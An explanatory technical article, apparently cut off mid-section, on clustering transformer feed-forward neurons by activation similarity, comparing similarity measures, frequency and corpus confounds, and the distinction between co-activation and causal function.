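# Clustering neurons by activation similarity to find functional groups in transformer models

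## Neurons, activations and what a functional group would be

Clustering neurons by activation similarity is a way to study the inside of a trained neural network. In language models, this network is usually a transformer. A researcher runs many texts through the network, records how strongly each neuron responds to each piece of text, and uses an algorithm to group neurons with similar records. Researchers hope that the resulting clusters correspond to parts of the model with recognisable jobs, such as handling French, closing brackets or adding numbers, though whether they do depends a good deal on what counts as a job.

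### The feed-forward layer as a sum

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives, at each position, a probability for every token that could come next. Inside, it keeps one vector per token, and a stack of blocks updates these vectors in turn. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer (or MLP), which processes every token separately. The feed-forward layers account for about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, according to Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, who write the layer as a sum over its neurons. In slightly simpler notation:

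$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{d_{ff}} a_i(x)\,v_i,\qquad a_i(x)=\sigma(k_i\cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector as it enters the layer, and $d_{ff}$ is the number of neurons. Neuron $i$ has input weights $k_i$ and an output vector $v_i$. Its activation on the token, $a_i(x)$, is the dot product of $k_i$ and $x$ passed through a nonlinearity $\sigma$. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron then adds $v_i$, multiplied by this activation, to the total. The formula leaves out bias terms, as Zhang and colleagues do. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes them, and the sum has the same form. That paper also gives the layer's usual width as four neurons for every entry of $x$.

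Suppose a toy layer has three neurons with input weights $(1,0)$, $(0,-1)$ and $(1,1)$, and its input for one token is $x=(2,1)$. The dot products are 2, −1 and 3, so after ReLU the activations are 2, 0 and 3. If the neurons' output vectors are $(0,1)$, $(5,5)$ and $(1,0)$, the layer's output is $2(0,1)+0(5,5)+3(1,0)=(3,2)$. The second neuron has the longest output vector but contributes nothing, because its activation on this token is 0.

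The two weight vectors go by several names. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, called them keys and values because they viewed the layer as a memory in which each key detects a pattern and each value holds what to retrieve. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, also defines a neuron as a key-value pair. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) uses "output vector" instead of "value", since attention already has keys and values. Llama models, which appear in several of the main studies, compute each activation by multiplying the results from two sets of input weights, but their layers still output a sum of output vectors, each multiplied by its activation.

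### The activation matrix

Clustering starts from a table of activations. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a matrix $A$ with $N$ rows and $M$ columns, where the entry $A_{n,m}$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on sample $m$. A sample can be a single token or a whole text. If it is a whole text, the neuron's activations on all the tokens have to be combined into one number. Yu and colleagues normalise each neuron's activations and average their magnitudes over the tokens, while Zhang and colleagues take the maximum. The maximum gives a high value to a neuron that activates strongly on just one word of a long document, even though its average is low.

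An invented matrix for four neurons and six tokens might look like this:

| | Le | chat | noir | The | cat | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Neuron 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A clustering algorithm compares rows. Neurons 1 and 2 have identical rows, so any sensible algorithm will put them in one cluster. A real matrix has many thousands of rows and perhaps millions of columns, and no two rows match exactly, so the algorithm groups rows that are similar.

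The output vectors do not appear in this table. The activation $a_i(x)$ depends on the input weights and on what earlier layers did, and $v_i$ enters only afterwards. Shuffling the output vectors among the neurons of a layer would break the model but leave that layer's rows unchanged. Activation similarity within a layer is therefore evidence about what neurons respond to, not about how they affect the rest of the model.

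### Three meanings of "functional group"

Calling a set of neurons a "functional group" conflates three claims: that they respond to the same inputs, that they carry the same information, and that they jointly cause some behaviour of the model.

Two neurons co-activate when they respond to the same inputs. *MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) groups neurons by co-activation. For each pair, it multiplies the two activation values on every input where both neurons are active, then adds up the products. On the invented matrix, neurons 1 and 2 score 9 + 4 + 16 = 29, while neurons 1 and 4 score only 7.

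Neurons 1 and 4 belong together if the standard is shared information. Every entry in row 4 is 4 minus the entry in row 1, so either activation can be calculated from the other, even though neuron 4 is strongest where neuron 1 is inactive. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) links neurons by the square of a rank correlation, which ignores the sign of the relation, so by its measure neurons 1 and 4 are as alike as neurons 1 and 2. Neurons can also respond to the same inputs but carry different information about them. For example, two neurons might both fire on every number, one in proportion to the number's size and the other in proportion to its distance from the start of the sentence.

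It is less clear how much this matters in practice. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) matched units between separately trained image networks, once by correlation and once by mutual information, which measures how much knowing one value reveals about another. In the first layer, seven of the eight best-matched pairs were the same under both measures. They concluded that correlation is adequate, though almost any measure ought to agree on the best-matched pairs.

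To find out whether neurons jointly cause something, a researcher has to interfere with the model. The standard tool is ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with zero, with its mean or with its value on another input. In terms of the formula, setting $a_i$ to zero deletes the term $a_i v_i$ from the sum. The researcher then compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after, often by the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

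$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

Here $p$ is the intact model's distribution, $q$ is the altered model's, and the sum runs over all possible next tokens $t$. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the intact model assigns a probability of 0.9 to *are* and 0.1 to *is*, and ablation changes both to 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

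A group is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it changes the output, and sufficient if the output survives when one keeps the group and ablates the other neurons under test. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, spread over six layers, that favour words beginning with a vowel after the article *an*. Ablating all six shifted the next-token distribution by a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping them, along with four neurons that matter across a large share of all prompts, and ablating the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers shifted it by only 0.053. With those other neurons ablated, removing any one of the six made almost no difference because the remaining five compensated, so a group can be necessary even when no single neuron in it is.

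Suppose neurons 1 and 2 in the invented matrix have opposite output vectors, $v$ and $-v$. Their activations are identical on every token, so they form a perfect cluster, but their contributions to the layer's output always cancel. On *noir*, for example, the pair adds $4v-4v=0$. Ablating both neurons therefore doesn't change the layer's output or the model's predictions, and the KL divergence is zero.

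Training is unlikely to produce such an exact cancellation. In a more likely case, neuron 1 makes the model more likely to output French words, while neuron 2 writes in a direction that no later layer uses. Ablating neuron 1 alone then damages the model's French as much as ablating both neurons, so the cluster's apparent function comes from only one of its members.

Co-activation is still relevant to cause. With ReLU, an inactive neuron adds nothing, so neurons that jointly produce a prediction through their activity at one token must all be active on that token. But their activations need not be similar over a whole corpus, since some of them may take part in many other behaviours. Neurons can also contribute to the same prediction by acting on different tokens. Shilov and colleagues point out that on "2+5=" some neurons might process the numbers at the earlier positions while others do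 the addition at the end.

There is also some evidence that the distinction matters in real networks. Hod and colleagues call a cluster coherent if its neurons respond to the same features of the input, and important if removing it hurts the network's performance. In image classifiers, their clusters were reliably more coherent than random sets of the same size from the same layer, at least for features other than the class label. The clusters were also important more often than chance would predict, but their average importance was not always higher than that of the random sets. Neuroscientists use separate terms for this distinction. *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* (Friston, Moran and Seth, 2013) defines "functional connectivity" as statistical dependence between two neural systems and "effective connectivity" as the influence of one on the other.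 Confusingly, "functional" connectivity does not imply that one system affects the other.

### Why people group neurons

One reason to cluster neurons is that there are too many to examine one at a time. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, or roughly 459,000 in total. A few hundred clusters would be manageable, provided that each has a function to describe. Explaining the model's behaviour requires that function to be causal.

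Networks can also contain redundant neurons. Li and colleagues suggested that one image network might use six units to represent faces where another uses five. If two neurons in a layer have output vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ and always have the same activation $a$, their combined output is $av_1+av_2=a(v_1+v_2)$, so a single neuron with output vector $v_1+v_2$ can replace both. Merging neurons this way requires activation rows that match closely, but the neurons don't need to do anything interesting.

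Clusters used to speed up a model have to meet even fewer requirements. In many ReLU models, most inputs activate only a small share of the neurons, and computing an inactive neuron takes time but adds nothing to the layer's output. *MoEfication* (Zhang et al.) aims to group neurons that tend to fire together into experts, which are blocks that the model switches on or off as a whole, so that the model can skip the blocks it does not expect to need. These experts succeed if they save time without hurting accuracy, whatever the neurons inside them do. A clustering that works well for compression is therefore only weak evidence that its clusters are functional units.

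### Where the idea came from

Brain-imaging researchers use a closely related method to divide the cortex into networks of regions whose activity rises and falls together. In 2011 Yeo and colleagues clustered the cortex of 1,000 healthy people into seven such networks, a map that *A spectrum of routing strategies for brain networks* reuses. Li and colleagues clustered units of image networks by correlation in 2015, and *MoEfication* brought co-activation grouping to transformers in 2021, motivated partly by the brain's sparse activity. In 2023 Zhang and colleagues looked in transformers for two properties taken from neuroscience: neurons specialise, and neurons with the same function sit together. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Configurable Foundation Models*, compare groups of neurons with the visual cortex and with Broca's area, a region involved in producing speech. *FNF* (2026)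 treats a model's neuron signals as if they came from a brain scanner and applies a standard imaging technique that separates a mixed recording into independent sources. The analogy is loose in at least one respect. A brain region has a physical location, but the order of neurons in a feed-forward layer is arbitrary, because reordering them along with their weights doesn't change the function the layer computes. Brain researchers also test their networks against separate task data, a practice worth copying. Du, DiNicola and colleagues (2024), in *Organization of the human cerebral cortex estimated within individuals*, estimated networks from resting scans of 15 people, then tested whether those networks predicted which regions would respond when the same people performed tasks.

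### Are neurons the right units?

Clustering neurons assumes that single neurons are reasonable units to sort. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated patterns, challenge that assumption because a partition puts each neuron in exactly one cluster. A popular alternative is to use sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a large set of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Shilov and colleagues object that this training rewards reconstructing the activations rather than capturing the model's computation. Neurons are already part of the model, so ablating one doesn't require a second network whose errors could affect the result.

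## Recording activations and measuring how alike two neurons are

Whether two neurons count as similar depends on the texts and tokens for which a researcher records their activations, and on the similarity formula. Changing any of these can move a neuron into another cluster, and the resulting clusters will not show that this has happened.

### Which layers, texts and tokens

The simplest approach is to compare neurons only within a layer. Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) do this in *Analytical FFN-to-MoE Restructuring via Activation Pattern Analysis* because they want to split each layer into experts. Yu and colleagues record every layer of three Qwen2.5 models together, so their clusters can span layers. Shilov and colleagues leave out the last two of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, where too many neurons seemed to matter on each prompt to form clean groups.

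Layers also differ in how specialised their neurons are. In *ExpertWeaver*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much each neuron's average activity varied between tasks such as translation and summarisation. Neurons in the first and last layers were about equally active on every task, while the middle layers contained many specialised neurons. Recording only a middle layer will therefore probably make the whole model look more specialised than it is.

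The amount of text varies widely between studies. Pei and colleagues use eight passages from Wikipedia articles, about 16,000 tokens in all. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) uses about 44,000 tokens from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English text. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) uses 20 million tokens from a general pretraining corpus. Shilov and colleagues use ten million prompts, half from educational web pages and half from Wikipedia and mathematical texts, plus roughly 470,000 prompts aimed at particular behaviours, such as writing code or switching languages.

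The amount of text needed depends on how rarely the neurons of interest fire. A neuron that fires on one token in 10,000 will fire about 2,000 times in Gerstner and Schütze's sample but only once or twice in Pei and colleagues' sample, too rarely to compare it with other neurons.

Keeping activations for every token gives the most data, but some studies are more selective. Dalvi and colleagues keep only the last piece of each word, when the model has processed the whole word. Shilov and colleagues keep only the last token of each prompt, because they study the prediction that follows it. Keeping only the last token can miss neurons that were active earlier in the text. *Sharing Matters* (2024), which compares neurons across languages and tasks, found that neurons inactive on one token of an input were generally active on at least one other.

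Many studies then reduce each text to one number per neuron, usually the maximum or the mean absolute activation. Comparing these numbers shows whether two neurons fire in the same texts, rather than on the same tokens. For example, a neuron that fires on opening brackets and one that fires on closing brackets never fire on the same token, so they show no similarity when compared token by token. But almost every text with an opening bracket also has a closing one, so their maxima over whole texts rise and fall together. Text-level similarity therefore tends to reflect topics and kinds of document, while token-level similarity can reflect much more local patterns.

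Summarising also leaves far fewer values per neuron to compare. Zhao and colleagues' main set has 240 texts, which gives each neuron 240 values. A layer of 14,336 neurons has about 100 million pairs. Even if all the neurons were independent and their values roughly normal, the highest correlation among those pairs would be about 0.35 by chance. With 10,000 independent values per neuron, it would be only about 0.06.

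The absolute value matters for neurons whose activations can be negative. A neuron that outputs 3 on half the tokens and −3 on the rest has a mean activation of 0, the same as a neuron that always outputs 0, but its mean absolute activation is 3. Taking absolute values after standardising, however, can erase differences between tokens. If a neuron outputs 1 on half the tokens and 0 on the rest, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation turns these values into 1 and −1. Their absolute values are all 1, so we can no longer tell from the neuron's row when it fires.

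### What counts as active

Some similarity measures require classifying each neuron as active or inactive, which is easy for ReLU. *MoEfication* (Zhang et al.) counts a neuron as active when its output is positive. By this standard, most inputs activated fewer than 10% of the neurons in the T5 models tested.

GELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU, multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input. Its output is almost never exactly zero and dips to about −0.17 for moderately negative inputs, so a researcher has to pick a cut-off above which a neuron counts as active. Zero is a natural choice because GELU's output is positive exactly when its input is, but with that cut-off a neuron with an output of 0.001 counts as active.

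Gated neurons, which Llama and most other recent models use, are harder. Each has two vectors of input weights, $w_{gate}$ and $w_{in}$. In SwiGLU, Llama's version, the activation is

$$a(x)=\mathrm{Swish}(g)\,u,\qquad g=w_{gate}\cdot x,\quad u=w_{in}\cdot x,\quad \mathrm{Swish}(g)=\frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}$$

Swish is close to $g$ when $g$ is large and positive, and stays between −0.28 and 0 when $g$ is negative. Since the gate $g$ and the input $u$ can each be positive or negative, there are four combinations:

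| Gate $g$ | Input $u$ | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | positive, can be large |
| positive | negative | negative, can be large |
| negative | negative | positive, at most 0.28 times the size of $u$ |
| negative | positive | negative, at most 0.28 times the size of $u$ |

For example, $g=2$ and $u=3$ give an activation of about 5.3, while $g=-1.3$ and $u=-3$ give about 0.8. Both activations are positive, but the two tokens produced very different values of $g$ and $u$.

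Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B for which the difference matters. Its output vector makes the word "again" more likely. The gate value $g$ was positive and the input value $u$ negative in 67.7% of cases, although they had expected the two to share a sign most of the time because the neuron's gate and input weights point in similar directions. The strongest of these activations tended to come before other adverbs, such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The link to "again" appeared only when $g$ and $u$ were both negative, which happened 17.34% of the time. The largest activations of this kind came where "again" was a likely next word, for instance after "once". A list of the neuron's largest positive activations would have missed this link, because they came from tokens where $g$ and $u$ were both positive, and Gerstner and Schütze found no obvious pattern there.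 The example shows that one row of activations can mix several kinds of event, but a single hand-picked neuron doesn't tell us how common such cases are.

Zhao and colleagues get around the problem by ignoring $u$ and averaging only the gate, $\mathrm{Swish}(g)$, over the tokens of each text. To check that the gate is informative, they kept only the half of each layer's neurons with the strongest gates on each token. The average score of Qwen2.5-7B on five benchmarks fell from 75.2 to 72.9, a smaller drop than two well-known methods of removing half the weights caused. The gate is therefore a good guide to which neurons a model can do without on a given token, but a worse guide to what they contribute. For example, two neurons with the same gate and opposite inputs have identical gate records, even though their activations have opposite signs.

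Pei and colleagues use the full activation and call a neuron active on a token if its absolute activation is among the ten largest in the layer. Every token therefore has exactly ten active neurons in each layer, however large or small the activations are. Llama-2-7B, one of their models, has 11,008 neurons per layer, so a neuron is active on about 15 of their 16,384 tokens on average. The typical neuron must be active on fewer, because a few neurons are active on most tokens, so many neurons are assigned to clusters based on only a handful of tokens.

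### How big the comparison gets

A full similarity matrix for Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 neurons has about 210 billion entries, which at four bytes each take about 840 GB. The matrix is symmetric, so half of it is enough, but 420 GB is still too much for ordinary hardware. A single layer needs only about 0.8 GB, and all 32 layers taken separately need 26 GB. This is a large part of why so many studies cluster within layers. Dalvi and colleagues could compare all of BERT's units at once because there were only 9,984 of them, which makes a matrix of 0.4 GB. (Their units are entries of the vectors that pass between blocks, not feed-forward neurons.)

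Storing the activations for one million tokens, at two bytes per activation, takes about 29 GB for one layer and 920 GB for the whole model. Pearson correlation, the most common measure, doesn't require keeping them. It can be computed from the sum of each neuron's activations, the sum of their squares, and the sum of the products for each pair of neurons. A program can process a batch of text, add to these running sums, and delete the activations. One matrix multiplication computes the sums of products for every pair in a batch.

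For the whole model, a program can compute the similarity matrix block by block and keep only each neuron's strongest partners. Storing 50 partners per neuron, with four bytes for the partner's index and four for the score, takes under 0.2 GB, but it rules out clustering algorithms that need every pairwise distance. Shilov and colleagues reduce the work earlier. For each prompt, they keep the five most influential neurons in each of 30 layers, which leaves 150 neurons and 11,175 pairs to count.

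### Measures that use the activation values

Let $a_{i,t}$ be the activation of neuron $i$ on token $t$, and $\bar a_i$ its mean over all $N$ tokens. The Pearson correlation between neurons $i$ and $j$ is

$$r_{ij}=\frac{\sum_t (a_{i,t}-\bar a_i)(a_{j,t}-\bar a_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_{i,t}-\bar a_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_{j,t}-\bar a_j)^2}}$$

Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is high when two neurons' activations rise above and fall below their own averages on the same tokens. It doesn't depend on the overall strength of the activations, so doubling one neuron's activations leaves it unchanged. It also doesn't capture relationships that aren't close to linear.

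A few extreme tokens can dominate the correlation between two neurons. If two unrelated neurons each have a standard deviation of 1 over 10,000 tokens, and both activations on one of those tokens are changed to 100, the covariance and both variances rise by about 1, so the correlation rises from 0 to about 0.5. A marker token that opens every text is a likely cause of this problem, so the correlations are worth recomputing without it. Replacing activations by their ranks, as Hod and colleagues do, also limits the effect of extreme values.

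Correlations between related neurons can be low. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) studied neurons that respond selectively to semantic roles, such as who performed an action. Pairs with the same role had an average correlation of about 0.24, against 0.10 for pairs with different roles. Some gap was to be expected, because the study had picked these neurons for their selectivity. Since even pairs with different roles averaged 0.10, zero is the wrong baseline for "unrelated" among such neurons.

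*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) sets a baseline in another way. The study looked for neurons in one GPT-2 model that closely matched neurons in separately trained copies. The best match among thousands of candidates will always look fairly good, so the study also mixed the neurons of each layer by a random rotation and found the best match among the mixtures. It counted only the excess over this baseline as evidence that individual neurons matched. A similar control would make sense for clusters within one model, since mixtures of neurons can correlate too.

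The absolute value $|r_{ij}|$ is the same for correlations of −0.9 and 0.9. Dalvi and colleagues turn it into a distance, $1-|r_{ij}|$, because they are looking for shared information. NeuroX, an open-source toolkit for analysing neurons, uses this distance by default. It also sets the correlation to zero when a neuron's activation never changes, since the formula would otherwise divide by zero. NeuroX has a second function for picking one neuron per cluster. According to its documentation, the results should be identical, but the code uses $1-r_{ij}$, so users should check which distance they are using. For a correlation of −0.9, the default distance is 0.1, close to the minimum of 0, while the alternative is 1.9, close to its maximum of 2.

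The choice makes little difference for ReLU neurons that rarely fire, because strong negative correlations between them are impossible. If two neurons each fire on a fraction $p$ of tokens and never together, the correlation between their on-off patterns is $-p/(1-p)$, which is only −0.11 at $p=0.1$.

For gated neurons, there is a better reason to ignore the sign of a correlation. Negating both a neuron's input weights $w_{in}$ and its output vector leaves the layer's output unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. But it also flips the sign of the neuron's activation on every token, and so the sign of its correlation with every other neuron. Two models that compute exactly the same function could therefore give different clusters under signed correlation but identical ones under absolute correlation.

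Cosine similarity leaves out the subtraction of the means:

$$\cos_{ij}=\frac{\sum_t a_{i,t}\,a_{j,t}}{\sqrt{\sum_t a_{i,t}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t a_{j,t}^2}}$$

*Emergent Specialization* (2025), which studies neurons that affect the prediction of rare words, uses cosine similarity to compare neurons regardless of how intensely they activate. Pearson correlation also ignores intensity, but unlike cosine similarity, it first subtracts each neuron's mean activation. If two neurons always have activations near 5, with small unrelated fluctuations, their cosine similarity is nearly 1 and their correlation is 0. For neurons that are silent on most tokens, the means are close to zero, so the two measures roughly agree.

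### Measures that count active tokens

The other measures use only whether each neuron is active. Say neuron $i$ is active on $n_i$ of the $N$ tokens, neuron $j$ on $n_j$, and both on $n_{ij}$.

The raw co-activation count, $n_{ij}$, is high for neurons that are often active together, but it does not adjust for how often each is active alone. *MoEfication* uses a version that weights each joint activation by its strength.

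Jaccard overlap divides the count by the number of tokens on which at least one of the neurons is active:

$$J_{ij}=\frac{n_{ij}}{n_i+n_j-n_{ij}}$$

It reaches 1 when the neurons are active on exactly the same tokens. It ignores tokens on which both are silent, so it doesn't show whether the overlap is more than expected by chance.

The phi coefficient is the Pearson correlation of the two on-off patterns:

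$$\phi_{ij}=\frac{N n_{ij}-n_i n_j}{\sqrt{n_i\,n_j\,(N-n_i)(N-n_j)}}$$

If the neurons were unrelated, they would be active together on about $n_i n_j/N$ tokens, which makes the numerator zero. Phi is positive when they are active together more often than that. It does not depend on how strongly they fire.

The z-score starts from the same comparison but measures the surprise in standard deviations:

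$$z_{ij}=\frac{n_{ij}-E_{ij}}{s_{ij}},\qquad E_{ij}=\frac{n_i n_j}{N},\qquad s_{ij}^2=\frac{n_i n_j (N-n_i)(N-n_j)}{N^2(N-1)}$$

Here $E_{ij}$ and $s_{ij}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the joint count if each neuron kept its number of active tokens but those tokens were chosen at random. Combining the two formulas gives $z_{ij}=\phi_{ij}\sqrt{N-1}$, so for a fixed number of tokens, phi and this z-score rank all pairs in the same order.

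### Frequent neurons look similar by accident

Suppose we record activations on 10,000 tokens. Neurons A and B are each active on 1,000 of them and active together on 300. If A and B were unrelated, we would expect them to be active together on $1{,}000\times1{,}000/10{,}000=100$ tokens, so they coincide three times as often as expected by chance. Neurons C and D are each active on 6,000 tokens and active together on 3,600, which equals the number expected by chance, $6{,}000\times6{,}000/10{,}000=3{,}600$.

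| Measure | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 300 | 3,600 |
| Jaccard | 300 / 1,700 = 0.18 | 3,600 / 8,400 = 0.43 |
| Cosine (on-off) | 300 / 1,000 = 0.30 | 3,600 / 6,000 = 0.60 |
| Phi | 0.22 | 0 |
| z-score | about 22 | 0 |

The raw count, Jaccard and cosine all put C and D ahead, although there is no relationship between them. Only phi and the z-score favour the pair with a real association. The arithmetic for phi is short: the numerator for A and B is $10{,}000\times300-1{,}000\times1{,}000=2$ million, the denominator is $1{,}000\times9{,}000=9$ million, and the ratio is 0.22. Multiplying by $\sqrt{9{,}999}\approx100$ gives the z-score. (A cruder model of chance, which treats each token as a separate coin toss, gives about 20.)

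The problem gets worse for neurons that are nearly always active. Two unrelated neurons that each fire on 99% of tokens have a Jaccard overlap of 0.98. When Pei and colleagues counted the 1,000 strongest neurons on each token as active, most neurons in Llama-2-7B were active on around 7% of tokens, but a separate group was active on nearly all of them. An algorithm that uses raw counts will tend to treat the neurons in that group as closely related to all the others.

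The two common remedies are to set the frequent neurons aside before clustering the rest, as Pei and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues do, and to correct for frequency. Shilov and colleagues do both. They use a z-score because raw counts favour frequent neurons, and they remove 17 neurons that were among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts. Their counts record which neurons influenced a prediction together rather than which were active together, but frequency confounds both measures.

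The z-score grows with the amount of text, so a high z-score shows that an association is unlikely to be due to chance but is a poor measure of its strength. At ten million tokens, a tiny association with a phi of 0.01 has a z-score of about 32. Shilov and colleagues require a z-score of at least 8, which corresponds to a phi of only about 0.0025 under the formula above with their ten million prompts.

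A threshold of 8 makes sense for this many comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B has about 105 billion pairs of neurons. If none were related and the scores followed a normal distribution, over two billion pairs would exceed 2, a common threshold for significance, by chance, and about one would exceed 6.7.

Co-activation counts for neurons that rarely activate don't follow a normal distribution. If two neurons are each active on ten tokens out of ten million, activating together just once gives a z-score above 300. Shilov and colleagues therefore also require a pair to activate together at least five times.

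Neighbouring tokens in a text are also not independent. Two neurons that respond to different features of legal writing will both be active repeatedly in one long contract. The formula counts these tokens as thousands of separate pieces of evidence, even though they all come from one document. Taking one token per text, or shuffling whole documents instead of single tokens, gives a more realistic estimate of how similar two neurons would look by chance.

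Phi can also be low when one neuron is active only on tokens where the other is active. Suppose neuron E is active on 100 tokens and neuron F on 1,000, including all of E's. E might respond to French verbs and F to French in general. Phi is only 0.30 and Jaccard 0.10, because F is usually active without E. Symmetric measures like these tend to separate a specialised neuron from the general one it depends on. The fraction $n_{ij}/n_i$ would reveal the relationship, since F is active on all of E's tokens but E is active on only a tenth of F's. However, most clustering algorithms need a single number per pair.

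A reasonable default is to measure the strength of an association with Pearson correlation or phi, and to filter out chance associations with a z-score and a minimum count. Jaccard and cosine similarity are safe only for comparing neurons that fire rarely and about equally often.

### How the choice of texts changes the answer

Correcting for frequency does not remove the influence of the texts. Imagine two neurons that are silent on English. On French, one fires on 20% of tokens and the other on a different 20%, with no more overlap than chance would give. Here is their phi coefficient on 10,000 tokens with different shares of French:

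| Share of French | Active tokens (each) | Joint tokens | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,000 | 400 | 0 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 200 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 200 | 40 | 0.18 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Each neuron behaves the same way in all of these texts. In the mixed texts, the two correlate because both fire only on French, and the correlation is stronger when French is rarer. In purely French text, that shared condition is always met, so the correlation vanishes. The mixed texts are more useful for finding neurons that handle French, but they give a false positive if the aim is to find neurons with the same function within French.

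In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual units in BERT, an early transformer. For unit 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from a collection of novels showed characters taking objects out of pockets and cases. Any one of these corpora alone would have suggested a clear but wrong interpretation of the unit. Across four corpora, the units studied showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

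Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect partly to the corpora. BERT represents sentences from the four corpora so differently that a linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy, which means each corpus tests a unit on its own narrow range of inputs. Random directions in BERT's activation space produced the illusion as often as single units did. The units they studied are entries of BERT's final-layer summary of a sentence, not feed-forward neurons, and they examined each unit separately, so the results aren't direct evidence about pairs. But if a unit's apparent meaning changes with the corpus, there is little reason to expect its list of similar units to stay the same.

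One response is to use more varied texts. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) makes this argument for its own neurons, whose strongest activations came from at least two parts of the Pile, a corpus made of many smaller datasets. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text. But as the French example shows, mixing more sources into a corpus also makes more neurons correlate merely because they respond to the same source.

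Some of those correlations may be real features of the model. *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (2026) found that when a recurring kind of context usually appears with a certain topic, the two share neurons. The paper attributes this to training, because a model that expects the usual topic will predict text better. If so, a correlation between topics in the texts can also exist in the model's weights. Activation records alone can't show whether a correlation is in the weights or only in the texts, but testing the model on texts that pair a familiar kind of context with an unusual topic could.

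At the other extreme, *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) computes correlations over the tokens of a single text, so each text has its own similarity matrix. This suits the study's purpose, which is to relate the pattern of correlations to the model's performance on the text. But one text is not enough to find stable groups. When *Sharing Matters* sorted neurons into four types by which languages activated them, almost no neuron kept its type across all the examples of a single task.

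The most direct tests of how much these choices matter for finished clusters come from work on speeding up models, where researchers cluster neurons using different texts and measure how well the resulting model performs. Zhao and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B, skipping a quarter of the feed-forward neurons on each token. Clusters from Flan-v2, a collection of varied language tasks, gave an average score of 67.0 on five benchmarks, against 65.8 for clusters from C4, a general web corpus. The original model scored 75.2. They credit the variety of tasks, but Flan-v2 also had the advantage of containing some of the same kinds of question as the benchmarks. The tasks they drew from it include HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC, which supply four of the five benchmark scores.

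Another experiment used fewer of the Flan-v2 tasks, scoring 63.9 with a quarter of them, 66.1 with half and 65.6 with three quarters. The drop at a quarter is large enough to take seriously. The dip between half and three quarters suggests that differences of about a point could be noise, and the gap between Flan-v2 and C4 is not much bigger. Each task contributed ten texts, so the smaller sets had less text as well as less variety, and the experiment doesn't show which mattered.

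Pei and colleagues compared Wikipedia and C4 as sources of text for recording activations in Llama-2-7B and concluded that the choice made little difference. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, were 44.0 with Wikipedia and 42.3 with C4. Their results for perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, give this conclusion less support, because each source produced a model that was better at its own kind of text. Perplexity on C4 text was 11.2 with Wikipedia as the source and 9.2 with C4, while on Wikipedia text it was 5.9 with Wikipedia and 7.0 with C4. Pei and colleagues fine-tuned at least the Wikipedia model after splitting its layers, so the clusters may not account for the whole gap.

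They also identified the most frequently active neurons separately on mathematics, science and code, and found that any two of the three sets overlapped by 80% to 86%. In their usual setup, each set contains three eighths of a layer's neurons, so two random sets would overlap by about 38%. This is good evidence that the same neurons are frequently active across subjects, but it doesn't show that the remaining neurons, which are the ones they cluster, would form the same groups on different texts. Shilov and colleagues, who looked for much smaller groups with far more data, found that their results were sensitive to the texts they used. A group can be missed if too few prompts activate it, so they added prompts for specific behaviours.

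Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. For clustering, that means computing the similarities separately on each kind of text before pooling them. In the French example, the correlation of 0.18 in the mixed texts would disappear in the French texts alone, and a researcher who had both numbers would know that the neurons are correlated only because they respond to the same language.

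## Choosing a clustering algorithm and the number of clusters

A clustering algorithm turns the similarities between neurons into groups. Algorithms differ in what they treat as a good group, so the same similarities can produce quite different clusters. Four invented neurons with these correlations are enough to show it:

| | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|
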